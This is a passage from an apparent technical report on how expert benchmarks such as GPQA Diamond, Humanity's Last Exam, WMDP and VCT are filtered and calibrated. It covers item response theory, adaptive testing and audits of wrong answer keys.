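| 1 of 1 | 31.8 | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 2 of 2 | 22.5 | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 35.7 | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| 3 of 3 | 15.9 | 0.9% | 12.4% |

Requiring more experts to agree lowers the share of wrong keys in the set if mistakes are separate. If mistakes are shared, it raises that share, because an additional expert catches no more wrong keys but still rejects some sound items through carelessness. Real cases lie between the two columns, and agreement rates alone can't show where, because agreement on a wrong key raises them just as agreement on a right one does. An expert check lowers the share of wrong keys only to the extent that experts agree with sound keys more often than with wrong ones.

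Requiring two of three experts to agree with the answer key is an attractive compromise. It keeps over 50% more sound items than requiring both of two experts to agree, and it suffers least from shared mistakes. Test-makers can also reduce shared mistakes by choosing validators trained in different laboratories and asking for their reasoning as well as their answers. A validator's agreement with the key is stronger evidence when it rests on a different argument from the writer's.

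### Why non-experts fail

A wrong answer key is only one of several reasons a non-expert may fail a question. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists four common flaws in benchmark questions: a wrong key, faulty grading, ambiguity, and testing something other than the intended skill. Any of these can make non-experts fail, and so can low effort, even on a good question.

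The intended reason for failing an item is missing knowledge, as when someone with no musical training fails the clarinet item. Only this kind of failure supports the claim that the item requires expertise.

Judged by the answers alone, a question about an obscure fact can look very similar to one that requires expertise. Non-musicians will not know which serial number a particular clarinet factory had reached by 1931, but neither will nearly all professional clarinettists. The question can still pass an expert check if the validators are allowed to look up the answer and know where to find it. It measures familiarity with a catalogue. Such questions probably favour AI models over people, since a model may have read the catalogue in training. They would inflate the model's performance relative to human specialists without showing that it understands the subject any better.

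Bad wording can separate experts from outsiders for a poor reason. If the clarinet item left out "B-flat", most players would assume it and answer C. A careful outsider who found out that there are also clarinets in C would see that D could be right too, and would have no way to choose. The outsider may then get the question wrong by being more careful than the players, who know what people in the field usually leave unsaid.

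Low effort can make an easy question look hard. If 70% of non-experts would answer a question correctly when trying, but half of the non-experts click an option at random, the observed success rate drops to 47.5%. The question's chance of surviving a three-person filter then rises from 0.22 to 0.54. GPQA's bonuses make low effort a less likely explanation for its results, but readers cannot rule it out for VCT.

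*KLEAR* (2026), a project on testing models in Korean, sorted 5,808 wrong answers that models gave on three benchmarks by their main cause. In 3,422 cases, or 59%, the model lacked the necessary knowledge or misremembered it. Most of the rest were failures to apply knowledge. Another 342 answers were wrong because the question was defective, and 262 because the model gave no valid answer. These shares won't carry over to people using a search engine, and they describe questions that had not been through a filter that raises the share of defective ones. Still, if about two in five failures on ordinary benchmarks have a cause other than missing knowledge, a test-maker should not assume that failures on a filtered benchmark are due to missing knowledge.

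With enough answers, researchers can tell some of these causes apart. People who are guessing spread their answers across the options, whereas when the answer key is wrong, the more able people tend to choose the same option, different from the one in the key. If experts are split between two options, the wording is a likely cause. Three answers are too few to show any of these patterns.

### Larger groups, fresh groups and their cost

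Having twelve non-experts answer each question instead of three would prevent most of the mistaken admissions. If the test-maker keeps a question when at most four of the twelve get it right, the cutoff is still one in three, and a question on which people can only guess is still kept with probability 0.84. But the probability of keeping a question that non-experts get right 50% of the time falls from 0.50 to 0.19, and for a question they get right 70% of the time, it falls from 0.22 to 0.01.

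Test-makers don't do this because it is too expensive. GPQA paid almost $100 an hour on average, and an attempt took 35 minutes on average. If non-experts earn the average rate, each additional non-expert answer costs about $58. Nine more answers for each of the 448 questions in the standard set would cost about $235,000, almost twice what the whole dataset cost. A test-maker can save much of this by working in two stages, giving every question to three people and then giving only the questions that pass to nine more. In the pool of 300 questions above, the second stage would need to cover only 156.

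Adding non-experts does not help catch wrong answer keys. It may even increase the share of miskeyed questions in the filtered set, because a larger group more reliably rejects sound but easy questions while miskeyed ones still pass. Paying for more expert answers addresses this problem, and at GPQA's budget of 15 minutes each one costs about $25, less than half as much as a non-expert answer. But specialists are hard to recruit, and anyone who has written or reviewed a question cannot be part of its baseline.

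One use of experts' answers is to find questions that nobody can answer. *MedRECT* (2025), a bilingual medical test, ran eleven configurations of AI models on 2,792 samples and kept the 1,057 that at least one and at most seven answered completely and that met one further condition. Dropping the samples that no model solved removes many defective questions, but also some of the hardest sound ones. In a test of expert knowledge, the minimum of one solver should apply to the experts, since non-experts are supposed to fail.

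Testing a fresh group of non-experts is a much cheaper way to get a fair baseline than using a larger filter. Having three new non-experts answer each of Diamond's 198 questions would take about 350 hours and cost about $35,000. Their 594 answers would estimate the average success rate to within about four percentage points either way, or somewhat more if the same people answer many questions. If the test-maker then dropped the questions this group found easy, the group would become another filter, and its score on the remaining questions would again be too low.

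A limited number of experts can either answer many questions once or answer fewer questions several times. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether models can tell a sound machine-learning study design from one with a planted flaw, took the first approach. Its 92 validators reviewed 210 items in a sample deliberately weighted toward items that were hard for baseline models. They picked the original design in 123, the tampered one in 73, and called 14 unclear. These results give a reasonable estimate of how people do on such items overall. For any one of the 73, though, a single opinion can't show whether the validator missed the flaw or the tampered design was just as good.

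## Estimating difficulty and discrimination

With answers from a larger and more varied group, researchers can estimate two properties of an item. *Difficulty* is how much ability a test-taker needs to have a given chance of answering correctly. *Discrimination* is how sharply the item separates higher-ability test-takers from lower-ability ones. Non-expert filters select for difficulty but not necessarily for discrimination, since an item can have either without the other.

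### Three classical statistics

The simplest measure of difficulty is the *proportion correct*, the share of test-takers who get the item right. A higher value means an easier item.

A standard measure of discrimination is the *item-total correlation*, which correlates each test-taker's mark on an item (1 or 0) with their total score on the test. Because the total includes the item, this correlation is slightly too high. The usual correction is to correlate the item with the score on all the other items, which gives the *item-rest correlation*.

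Another way to measure a question's discrimination in a filtered test is to subtract the percentage of non-experts who answer it correctly from the percentage of experts who do. This doesn't require a total score, but someone has to decide in advance who counts as an expert.

The table shows invented answers by three musicians and three non-musicians to five music items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
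|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musician A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Musician B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Musician C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-musician D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-musician E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-musician F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Proportion correct | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Item-rest correlation | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Expert rate minus non-expert rate | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

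Items 4 and 5 are equally hard, since two of the six people got each one right. The two strongest musicians got item 4 right. Item 5 was answered correctly by one of the strongest musicians and a non-musician who got nothing else right, so it doesn't separate stronger musicians from weaker ones. Its uncorrected item-total correlation would be 0.28, but only because the item counts towards the total.

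All five items would pass GPQA's non-expert rule, because at most one of the three non-musicians answered each item correctly. The rule doesn't distinguish item 4 from item 5. An item that all six people answered incorrectly would also pass. Its expert and non-expert rates would both be zero, and its correlation would be undefined because the scores on it wouldn't vary.

Items 2 and 3 have the same item-rest correlation but very different gaps between experts and non-experts. Non-musician D did as well overall as musician C, so it makes no difference to the correlation which of them answers an item correctly. It does change the gap, because only C is labelled an expert. The gap can therefore mislead if the labels are poor, and the correlation can mislead if the other items are poor. On a test made up mostly of questions about clarinet serial numbers, the items with the highest correlations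 would be those that best identify people who collect clarinet catalogues.

These statistics work for AI models as well as people. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies them to 66 models' answers to 567 items from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. One item had an item-rest correlation of 0.84. Others had correlations near zero or below, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on these items than weaker models. The same analysis, repeated with 72 newer models, covered 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more answer options. A smaller proportion of those items discriminated poorly, but some did despite having passed expert review.

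### Item response curves

The proportion of test-takers who answer an item correctly depends as much on who took the test as on the item. Nearly everyone at a conservatoire would get the clarinet item right, while physicists would do little better than guess. *Item response theory* (IRT) tries to separate these two influences by giving each test-taker an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, *b*, on the same scale. An item's curve gives the probability *P* of a correct answer at each ability.

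The one-parameter formula uses only difficulty:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*)))

When ability equals difficulty, *P* is one half. Every item's curve has the same shape, and *b* slides it left or right.

The two-parameter formula adds discrimination, *a*:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A larger discrimination *a* makes the curve steeper around the difficulty *b*. If *a* is zero, the curve is flat and everyone has the same chance of answering correctly. If *a* is negative, more able test-takers are less likely to answer correctly.

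The three-parameter formula adds a floor, *c*, for guessing:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

On a four-option item, *c* is usually about 0.25, so the chance of a correct answer at θ = *b* is about 0.625, halfway between *c* and 1.

Suppose a beginner, a good student and a professional, with abilities of −1, 1 and 3, try an item with a difficulty of 1.

| Curve, all with *b* = 1 | θ = −1 | θ = 1 | θ = 3 |
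|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Two parameters, *a* = 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Three parameters, *a* = 1.5, *c* = 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Three parameters, *a* = 0.2, *c* = 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The last two rows have the same difficulty and floor. When *a* is 1.5, the professional is more than three times as likely as the beginner to be right. When *a* is 0.2, the professional's advantage is 15 percentage points, and a correct answer is very weak evidence of which of them gave it.

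### Where an item measures well

An item tells a test-maker more about some test-takers than about others. To see where it is most useful, let *x* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log-likelihood of the answer is *x* ln *P* + (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *P*). Differentiating with respect to ability gives *P*′(*x* − *P*) / (*P*(1 − *P*)), where *P*′ is the slope of the item's curve. At the test-taker's true ability this quantity averages zero, and its variance is the *Fisher information*:

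*I*(θ) = *P*′² / (*P*(1 − *P*))

On a two-parameter curve, *P*′ equals *aP*(1 − *P*), so the information simplifies to *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). This is largest at θ = *b*, where *P* is one half, so an item best measures people who have an even chance of getting it right. The maximum is *a*²/4, so doubling the discrimination quadruples the information at that point.

A guessing floor reduces an item's information by the largest proportion for weaker test-takers. If nobody can guess, the item with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1 gives information of 0.10, 0.56 and 0.10 at abilities of −1, 1 and 3. With a floor of 0.25, it gives 0.01, 0.34 and 0.08, and the peak moves slightly above *b*. A correct answer from a beginner is weak evidence of knowledge when there is a floor, because a lucky guess explains it nearly as well.

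Information adds up across items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. With a hundred items like this one, the standard error would be 0.17 for the student, 0.36 for the professional and 0.89 for the beginner. A test that passed a strict non-expert filter has this profile by design, so it can't show whether a weak model is improving until the model does better than guessing. The best items for telling whether a model has reached expert level are those that specialists get right about half the time, or somewhat more often if guessing is possible. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% on GPQA Diamond is in the other flat region, at the top of most of the curves, where each further correct answer adds little information about ability.

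### Fitting the curves

The test-maker starts with a grid of right and wrong answers, with one row per test-taker and one column per item, and knows neither the abilities nor the item parameters. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) describes one common approach. The software starts with rough values. It holds the item parameters fixed and finds the abilities that best explain the answers, then holds the abilities fixed and finds the best item parameters. It repeats both steps until the values stop changing. The final values may not be the best solution, because the formula multiplies discrimination by ability.

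The scale's origin and unit are arbitrary. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling both and halving every discrimination. Researchers therefore fix the scale, often by giving the test-takers an average ability of zero and a standard deviation of one. An ability of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of that particular group. Discriminations may not be comparable across studies, since Takayama and Shimizu multiply *a* by 1.702 in their formula and others don't.

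How many test-takers are enough? There is no single minimum, but a calculation under favourable conditions gives an idea. Suppose an item has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, nobody guesses, abilities follow a standard normal distribution, and the analyst somehow knows every ability exactly. The 95% margins of error are then approximately these:

| Test-takers | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | ±1.2 | ±1.5 |
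| 29 | ±0.8 | ±1.0 |
| 100 | ±0.4 | ±0.5 |
| 500 | ±0.2 | ±0.2 |
| 1,000 | ±0.1 | ±0.2 |

With 29 test-takers, the interval for discrimination runs from about 0 to about 2, so the analyst couldn't tell an average item from a useless one. Estimating discrimination to within a quarter of its true value takes over 400 test-takers. Real studies need more because they also have to estimate test-takers' abilities, and because very hard items and guessing widen the interval. Analysts with small samples often use a prior, an assumption about the plausible range of the parameters, which makes the estimates more stable by pulling them towards a typical value.

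Nobody is likely to find several hundred virologists to take VCT. AI models are much easier to test, but their number is limited, and Takayama and Shimizu warn that item estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples.

Running the same model many times does not solve this. Suppose a model with an ability of 1 answers an item correctly in 73% of a thousand runs. Those runs establish the height of the item's curve at one point, but many curves go through that point. One has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, another has *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5, and a third has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1. Only responses from test-takers of other abilities can show which curve is right. Repeated runs do reduce the noise in one model's row of the grid, but as Takayama and Shimizu put it, they do not create additional independent respondents. Closely related models, such as successive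 releases from one company, probably fall somewhere between repeated runs and new respondents.

Parameters fitted on AI models also need not hold for people. A shared set of item parameters assumes that a person and a model of equal ability have the same chance on every item, and that can easily fail, as it would for the clarinet serial numbers if a model had read the catalogue. (Psychometricians call such a difference *differential item functioning*, and it matters most when models and human experts share a scale.)

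### Predicting discrimination without human test-takers

If a model could predict how well an item separates stronger from weaker test-takers, a test-maker could skip much of this. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, using 793 English reading-comprehension items for which Cambridge had published discrimination values from trials with students. They gave 42 models each item with its correct answer and asked for a discrimination value. Three of the four prompts they used told the model to act as a weak, average or strong student, respectively.

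Most of the 168 combinations of model and prompt were almost no help in predicting discrimination among items written for the same level of learner. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual discrimination was 0.012. The highest was 0.172, which overstates the method's performance because the researchers selected it from all 168 results. Including a few worked examples in the prompt helped models match the usual range of values and the differences between learner levels, but not identify which items within a level discriminated better. Conventional text-analysis methods trained on the human values did no better within levels, with correlations from −0.076 to 0.014.

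Chen and colleagues then tried treating the models as test-takers. They had all 42 answer the items under each prompt and calculated item-rest correlations from the answers. These correlated at 0.231 with the human values, which is better than asking for predictions but still weak. If a test-maker used the method to choose a fifth of the items for human review, it would catch 41% of the items that discriminated poorly among students, about twice as many as a random choice. The estimates themselves were less accurate than giving every item the average human value.

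Nearly all the signal behind that 0.231 came from differences between models, which only partly resemble the differences between students. Using 42 different models with one prompt each gave 0.210, while using four prompts on a single model gave an average of −0.006. Telling a model to act as a weak student had little effect, since accuracy was on average only 0.56 percentage points higher under the "strong" prompt than under the "weak" prompt.

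One of their incidental findings was that harder items tended to discriminate less across the whole set, with a correlation of −0.374 between difficulty and discrimination. The items tested reading comprehension, which is very different from virology, and part of the pattern reflects differences between learner levels. The finding is still a reason to doubt that filtering for difficulty will also produce items that separate people well.

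### The fit to WMDP's biology items

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted two-parameter curves to six safety tests, including the biology part of WMDP. The WMDP fit used 29 models and 1,273 items, fewer than the 1,520 items that Li and colleagues describe.

Their scale runs in the opposite direction from the one above. Because WMDP measures dangerous knowledge, they score a wrong answer as "safe" and give it a 1, and they give a correct answer a 0. A model with high "ability" in this fit therefore knows little biology, and an item with high "difficulty" is an easy question that even such models tend to answer correctly. Readers can recover the ordinary scale by reversing the signs of θ and *b*. Discrimination stays the same, so the findings about it hold on either scale.

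Spagliardi and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each test's discriminations by their mean. WMDP biology had the highest value of the six tests, at 0.97, and SimpleSafetyTests, a short set of plainly harmful requests, had the lowest, at 0.46. Most WMDP items discriminated weakly, and a small number discriminated very well. An item's information depends on the square of its discrimination, *a*, so the information is concentrated in even fewer items. If the discriminations followed a log-normal distribution with this spread, the most discriminating tenth of the items would supply about 64% of the total *a*², compared with 34% for a test with SimpleSafetyTests' spread. The log-normal distribution is an assumption, but the order of magnitude is probably right. A model's WMDP score is an average over more than a thousand items, most of which hardly help to tell one model from another.

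Some of the spread may be an artefact. With 29 models, each item's discrimination estimate is very uncertain, and random error alone would make the items look more varied than they are. The prior on discrimination partly counteracts this. The AIR-Bench 2024 test had nearly the same spread, 0.92, with 82 models, so the small sample can't explain all of it.

Without a guessing parameter, the fitted discriminations may also understate how well some of the hardest WMDP questions separate knowledgeable models. A two-parameter curve has to fall towards zero at low knowledge. When guessing makes accuracy level off at about 25% instead, the best fit is a flatter curve.

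The prior allows only positive values of the discrimination parameter *a*. If stronger models get an item wrong more often than weaker ones, its estimated discrimination is near zero rather than negative. An item-rest correlation would be negative for such an item, which is useful when looking for wrong answer keys.

Spagliardi and colleagues check the fit by comparing predicted and observed success rates for each item. The typical error on WMDP biology was about 4 percentage points, the largest of the six tests. The check uses the same answers as the fit, so it shows that the curves describe these 29 models but doesn't test whether they would predict another model's results. The researchers say that the parameters are specific to the models they tested and are not intrinsic properties of the items.

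### FUSE and the items at the floor

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a more cautious approach to a similar problem in *FUSE*, a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities across models. They gave 3,773 four-option biology and chemistry items to twelve commercial models. They judged that twelve answers per item were far too few to estimate each item's discrimination, so they fixed *a* at 1 and *c* at 0.25 for every item and estimated only difficulty.

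They get difficulty directly from the share *p* of the twelve models that answered correctly:

*b* = ln((1 − *p*) / (*p* − 0.25))

This formula comes from setting ability to zero in the curve and solving for *b*, as if one average model had produced all twelve answers. If ten of the twelve are right, *b* is −1.25, and if four are right, it is 2.08. If three are right, *p* is 0.25 and the formula divides by zero. If two or fewer are right, it takes the logarithm of a negative number.

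Under the assumed curve, an item's success rate is always above the guessing rate, however hard the item is. If every test-taker is guessing, the data can't distinguish a hard item from a much harder one or show how difficult either is. Jin and colleagues set *p* to 0.251 for every item at or below the guessing rate, which gives each a difficulty of 6.62. An item that three models answered correctly therefore gets the same difficulty as one that none did, while an item that four models answered correctly gets 2.08.

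Chance strongly affects which items three or fewer of the twelve models answer correctly. If all twelve guess at random on an item, three or fewer will be right about 65% of the time. In the other 35% of cases, the item gets an ordinary-looking difficulty estimate that reflects only chance.

Difficulty filters like those of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are designed to select these items. A test-maker can still calibrate them by including people or models who know the answers, so that each item's curve rises somewhere within the group's range of ability. But when a new test is the hardest one for every available model, the models' results can't distinguish difficult items from broken or unanswerable ones.

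The guessing floor also makes a model's ability estimate depend on which questions it got right. Under the plain one-parameter formula, two models with the same number of correct answers to the same items get the same ability. With a floor, a correct answer to a very hard item counts for less because it could easily be a guess. In the equation for a model's ability, each item's result has a weight of (*P* − *c*) / (*P*(1 − *c*)). For a model with an ability of zero, that weight is 0.8 on an item of difficulty zero and about 0.005 on one of the items set to 6.62, so a correct answer to one of the hardest questions counts for about 1/150 as much as a correct answer to a middling one. That is reasonable if the model guessed, but if it knew the answer, the kind of knowledge that a filtered test is meant to detect adds almost nothing to its estimated ability.

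Jin and colleagues report that ranking models by IRT ability and by raw accuracy gives nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.986 in biology and 1.000 in chemistry. GPT-5.5 led both subjects, with 88.2% correct in biology and 79.5% in chemistry. The IRT scale's advantages are that it gives each ability estimate a standard error, between 0.09 and 0.16, and can link future versions of the question bank through shared items, though the team has tried this linking only on synthetic data. The main standard errors treat the item difficulties as known. Leaving out one model at a time and recalibrating barely changed the rankings.

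The scale also measures something broader than its name suggests. By the researchers' classification, only 304 of the 3,773 items concern hazard-specific knowledge, and 265 of those are chemistry. The other items in the bank cover prerequisite science and are taken partly from Chinese college-entrance exams. Scoring the models only on the 304 items left the ranking broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.93, but it lowered accuracy for eleven of the twelve models, by as much as 7.3 points, and put DeepSeek-V4-Pro narrowly ahead of GPT-5.5. Empty replies also count as wrong answers, so a model gets a lower knowledge estimate when its provider silently blocks a question. Jin and colleagues say their results support the scale's precision within the current question bank but do not establish its validity outside it.

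### What adaptive testing saves

Once a test-maker has item parameters, there is little reason to give every item to every model. *Adaptive testing* starts with a provisional ability estimate, often the average, and picks the item with the most Fisher information at that ability. After each answer, the software updates the estimate and picks again. The next item is harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. Testing stops after a set number of items or when the standard error is small enough.

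Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) developed the method that Spagliardi and colleagues later applied to WMDP, and described it in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. Hofmann's team fitted curves to results from 102 models on six general tests, then used those curves to track six other models through training. They report that, on MMLU, the method gave smoother training curves than random selection, with fifty times fewer items.

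A short test can largely reproduce the ranking of models on WMDP biology, and choosing its items adaptively improves the match only slightly over choosing them at random. Spagliardi and colleagues repeatedly set aside ten models and compared their ranking on a small set of items with their ranking on all 1,273. The correlation was 0.90 with 78 adaptively chosen items, 94% fewer than the full set, and 0.86 with 78 random items and an ordinary percentage score. With 234 items, it was 0.92 for adaptive selection and 0.91 for random selection. On SafetyBench, another of the six tests, random selection was better than adaptive selection once the sample was large.

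There was also little money to save, since running all 29 models on WMDP biology and the much longer SafetyBench cost about $100 in total. Adaptive testing is more useful when each answer is expensive, as when a specialist has to mark it or a model has to work for hours in a simulated laboratory. It could also help with human baselines, since a virologist can answer twenty well-chosen items in far less time than a hundred. But the test-maker would need item parameters that hold for virologists.

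Hofmann and colleagues also claim that their method improves validity, in the narrow sense of how well a model's rank on one test predicts its rank on another test of the same ability, such as two tests of commonsense reasoning. With ten items per test, the predicted rank was off by an average of 20.0 places when items were chosen at random and scored by percentage correct. Scoring those items with IRT reduced the error to 14.1 places, and choosing items adaptively reduced it to 10.1. On longer tests, the scoring accounted for most of the improvement. These results are good evidence that weighting items by their parameters removes noise, but they have no bearing on whether either test measures what its makers intended, or whether a high score on a biology test means that a model could help someone in a laboratory.

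The selection rule uses item statistics, not subject matter. If WMDP's most discriminating items separate models mainly by how many open-access biology papers they were trained on, adaptive testing will be faster but will still rank the models by that exposure. It may also skip whole topics whose items discriminate weakly, which makes it a poor choice for a developer who wants to measure a model's knowledge of each step of a possible attack.

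Adaptive testing is also weakest with the models that developers most need to measure. Hofmann and colleagues note that items none of the original models solved all get effectively the same maximum difficulty. A new model that outperforms all the original ones soon reaches those items, and the fitted curves can't be used to tell which items are harder. They suggest refitting the curves regularly with newer models, which requires first testing those models on the full set of items.

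## Wrong and disputed answer keys

When every available model fails an item, the item may be very hard or its key may be wrong. A non-expert filter makes a wrong key more likely, because items with wrong keys pass it more easily than sound ones. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of how models explain their answers, cites an error rate of about 6.7% for the keys in MMLU and lists virology as one of three subjects where the errors cluster.

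### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used one of these tools, Crow, and independent specialists to compare the official answers with peer-reviewed research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) gives the rounded results: research supported about 50% of the answers, directly contradicted about 30%, and left about 20% open to interpretation. FutureHouse's more exact figure for contradicted answers was 29% (±3.7 percentage points), or about 93 questions.

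The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading* slightly overstates the audit's finding, because the audit counted answers that conflict with published papers, and a correct answer can do that. But some of the answers it flagged are hard to defend. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the answer key gave oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever existed, that chemists expect it to be a solid, and that papers on noble gas abundance don't count it as part of the Earth.

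FutureHouse blamed wrong answer keys on the rule that leading models had to fail each question, since a question with a wrong key easily meets that rule. Reviewers would have had trouble catching these errors because their instructions didn't require them to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

The organisers then ran their own check on a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Their figure rose to 25% when they counted every question to which even one expert objected, so the threshold for calling a question disputed accounts for seven of the eleven points between 18% and FutureHouse's 29%. The remaining four points are only slightly more than FutureHouse's margin of error. The two checks also covered somewhat different questions, and FutureHouse looked for contradicting papers while the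 organisers asked experts for their judgments.

If one objection is enough to flag an answer, adding reviewers raises the share of answers flagged. For example, if three reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of sound answers, independently of one another, at least one will object to 27% of them, but two or more will object to only about 3%. Requiring a majority therefore flags fewer sound answers, but it misses errors that only one reviewer knows enough to see.

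The organisers defended 18% as normal for difficult expert tests, noting that doctors often disagree about complex cases. That is reasonable about medicine but a weak defence of this test, because Phan and colleagues required questions to have unambiguous answers that experts in the subject accept. A question on which competent specialists disagree fails that requirement even if its key is right.

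In a larger check, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba had specialists review all 2,500 questions and had AI models attempt each one as a cross-check. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. More of the test may have been sound than the 27% accepted unchanged, because some revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores, and many of the uncertain questions were in subjects where the team found answers hard to verify.

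Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first review, 38.2% had an invalid answer. If biology questions failed that review as often as questions on the whole test did, about 28% of biology keys would be wrong, which is close to FutureHouse's figure. That assumption is untested, though, and both teams relied partly on AI models to find the problems.

### How many of GPQA Diamond's keys are sound

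David Rein estimated GPQA's error rate in a post on an NYU site after social media users pointed out a mistake in one question. Expert agreement of 65% means up to 35% of the questions could be faulty. Counting validators' admitted mistakes as agreement raises the agreement rate to 74% and lowers the maximum share of faulty questions to 26%.

Those figures cover every question the team collected. For the 198 questions in Diamond, which were selected more strictly, Rein put the share of sound questions between 74% and 100%. The range extends below 100% because a validator can choose the keyed answer for a bad reason. Rein guessed that such false agreement was rare but said he had not measured it. He suggested that measuring it would require writers and validators to sit down together and compare their reasoning on each question.

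The 74% estimate is probably much too low for Diamond. The estimate assumes that every unexplained disagreement reflects a fault in the question, although some validators must have made mistakes they never noticed. It also doesn't include the benefit of selecting questions on which the experts agreed. The true figure could still be below 74%, because the non-expert filter has the opposite effect.

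New experts recruited for *FindTheFlaws* disputed the answer keys of seven of Diamond's 198 questions, leaving 191, or 96.5%. Seventeen of the 20 experts had PhDs. For several of the seven questions, one of GPQA's original validators had already expressed doubt about the answer, so rereading the validators' comments would have been an easy way to find some of the suspect questions before release.

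Model scores provide another check on the range. Let *s* be the share of sound questions, *h* the share of those that a model answers correctly, and *g* the share of faulty questions on which it happens to choose the key. Then:

score = *sh* + (1 − *s*)*g*

Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on Diamond, or about 191 of 198 questions. If only 74% of Diamond were sound, about 147 questions would be sound and 51 faulty. Even if Astra answered every sound question correctly, it would have had to match the key on about 44 of the 51 faulty ones. Guessing would match about 13.

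Since *h* can't exceed 1, the share of sound questions is at least (score − *g*)/(1 − *g*). At least 95% of Diamond is sound if Astra matches faulty keys a quarter of the time, and at least 93% if it matches them half the time. This is good evidence against the lower part of Rein's range, unless Astra learned the answers from a copy of the test.

By the same calculation, if the seven disputed keys are wrong, a model that knows everything else should score about 97.3% with lucky guesses. That is only two questions more than Astra, so little room remains at the top. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard on 1 September 2026 with 95.45%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 94.4% there and 95.3% at Artificial Analysis. This difference between two runs of the test is almost as large as the one-point gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and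 Astra at Artificial Analysis, so the order of the leading models on Diamond now means very little. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls the test "clearly saturated".

### Whether errors only lower the ceiling

Rein argues in the NYU post that a test with many mistakes can still be useful. He assumes that models learn to answer sound questions before they learn to match faulty answer keys. If so, and if 74% of the questions are sound, researchers can compare models up to a score of about 74% and ignore differences above it.

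The formula for the score supports part of this argument. If every model matches faulty keys at the same rate, the scores rank models correctly by how much they know. However, the errors shrink every difference between models by the factor *s*. When 74% of questions are sound, two models that know 50% and 70% of the material will score about 15 points apart instead of 20.

*Lie to Me* makes the stronger claim that wrong keys cannot affect comparisons between its twelve models because all of them face the same questions. This holds only if the models also match the faulty keys equally often. Zhai and colleagues provide data on this by scoring models on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam before and after correcting the questions and answers. The table shows five of the models, and "corrected questions" are those in which the team changed the question or the answer.

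| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The models ranked in the same order on the full test, as Rein would expect. But the errors had lowered scores at every level, even far below any ceiling, and by different amounts. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5 points and Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Some of the increase may be circular. AI models helped to check the answers and propose repairs, so the new keys may favour answers that models already gave.

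Model rankings can change much more when scores are near the maximum. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after the questions were revised. When nearly every model can solve the sound problems, the ranking depends on the faulty ones. This supports Rein's advice to stop comparing models at the ceiling but contradicts the claim that errors leave comparisons unaffected.

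Rein's argument also concerns comparisons between models, whereas a test of hazardous knowledge often has a fixed threshold. Suppose that a developer treats a score of 80% as a warning sign and that a quarter of the answer keys are wrong. A model that knows all the material and never matches a wrong key will score 75%, so the developer would see no warning sign.

### Models that predict the writers' mistakes

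A model can score above the ceiling by choosing wrong answers that the question writers also chose. Rein argues that many mistakes are predictable because they come from common misconceptions or obvious slips. The GPQA physics question that prompted his post misapplied a technical term and contained a wrong coefficient. A physicist told him that the keyed answer was still recognisable from general properties that any correct answer must have. An expert or a model could therefore consistently choose the keyed answer to a faulty question.

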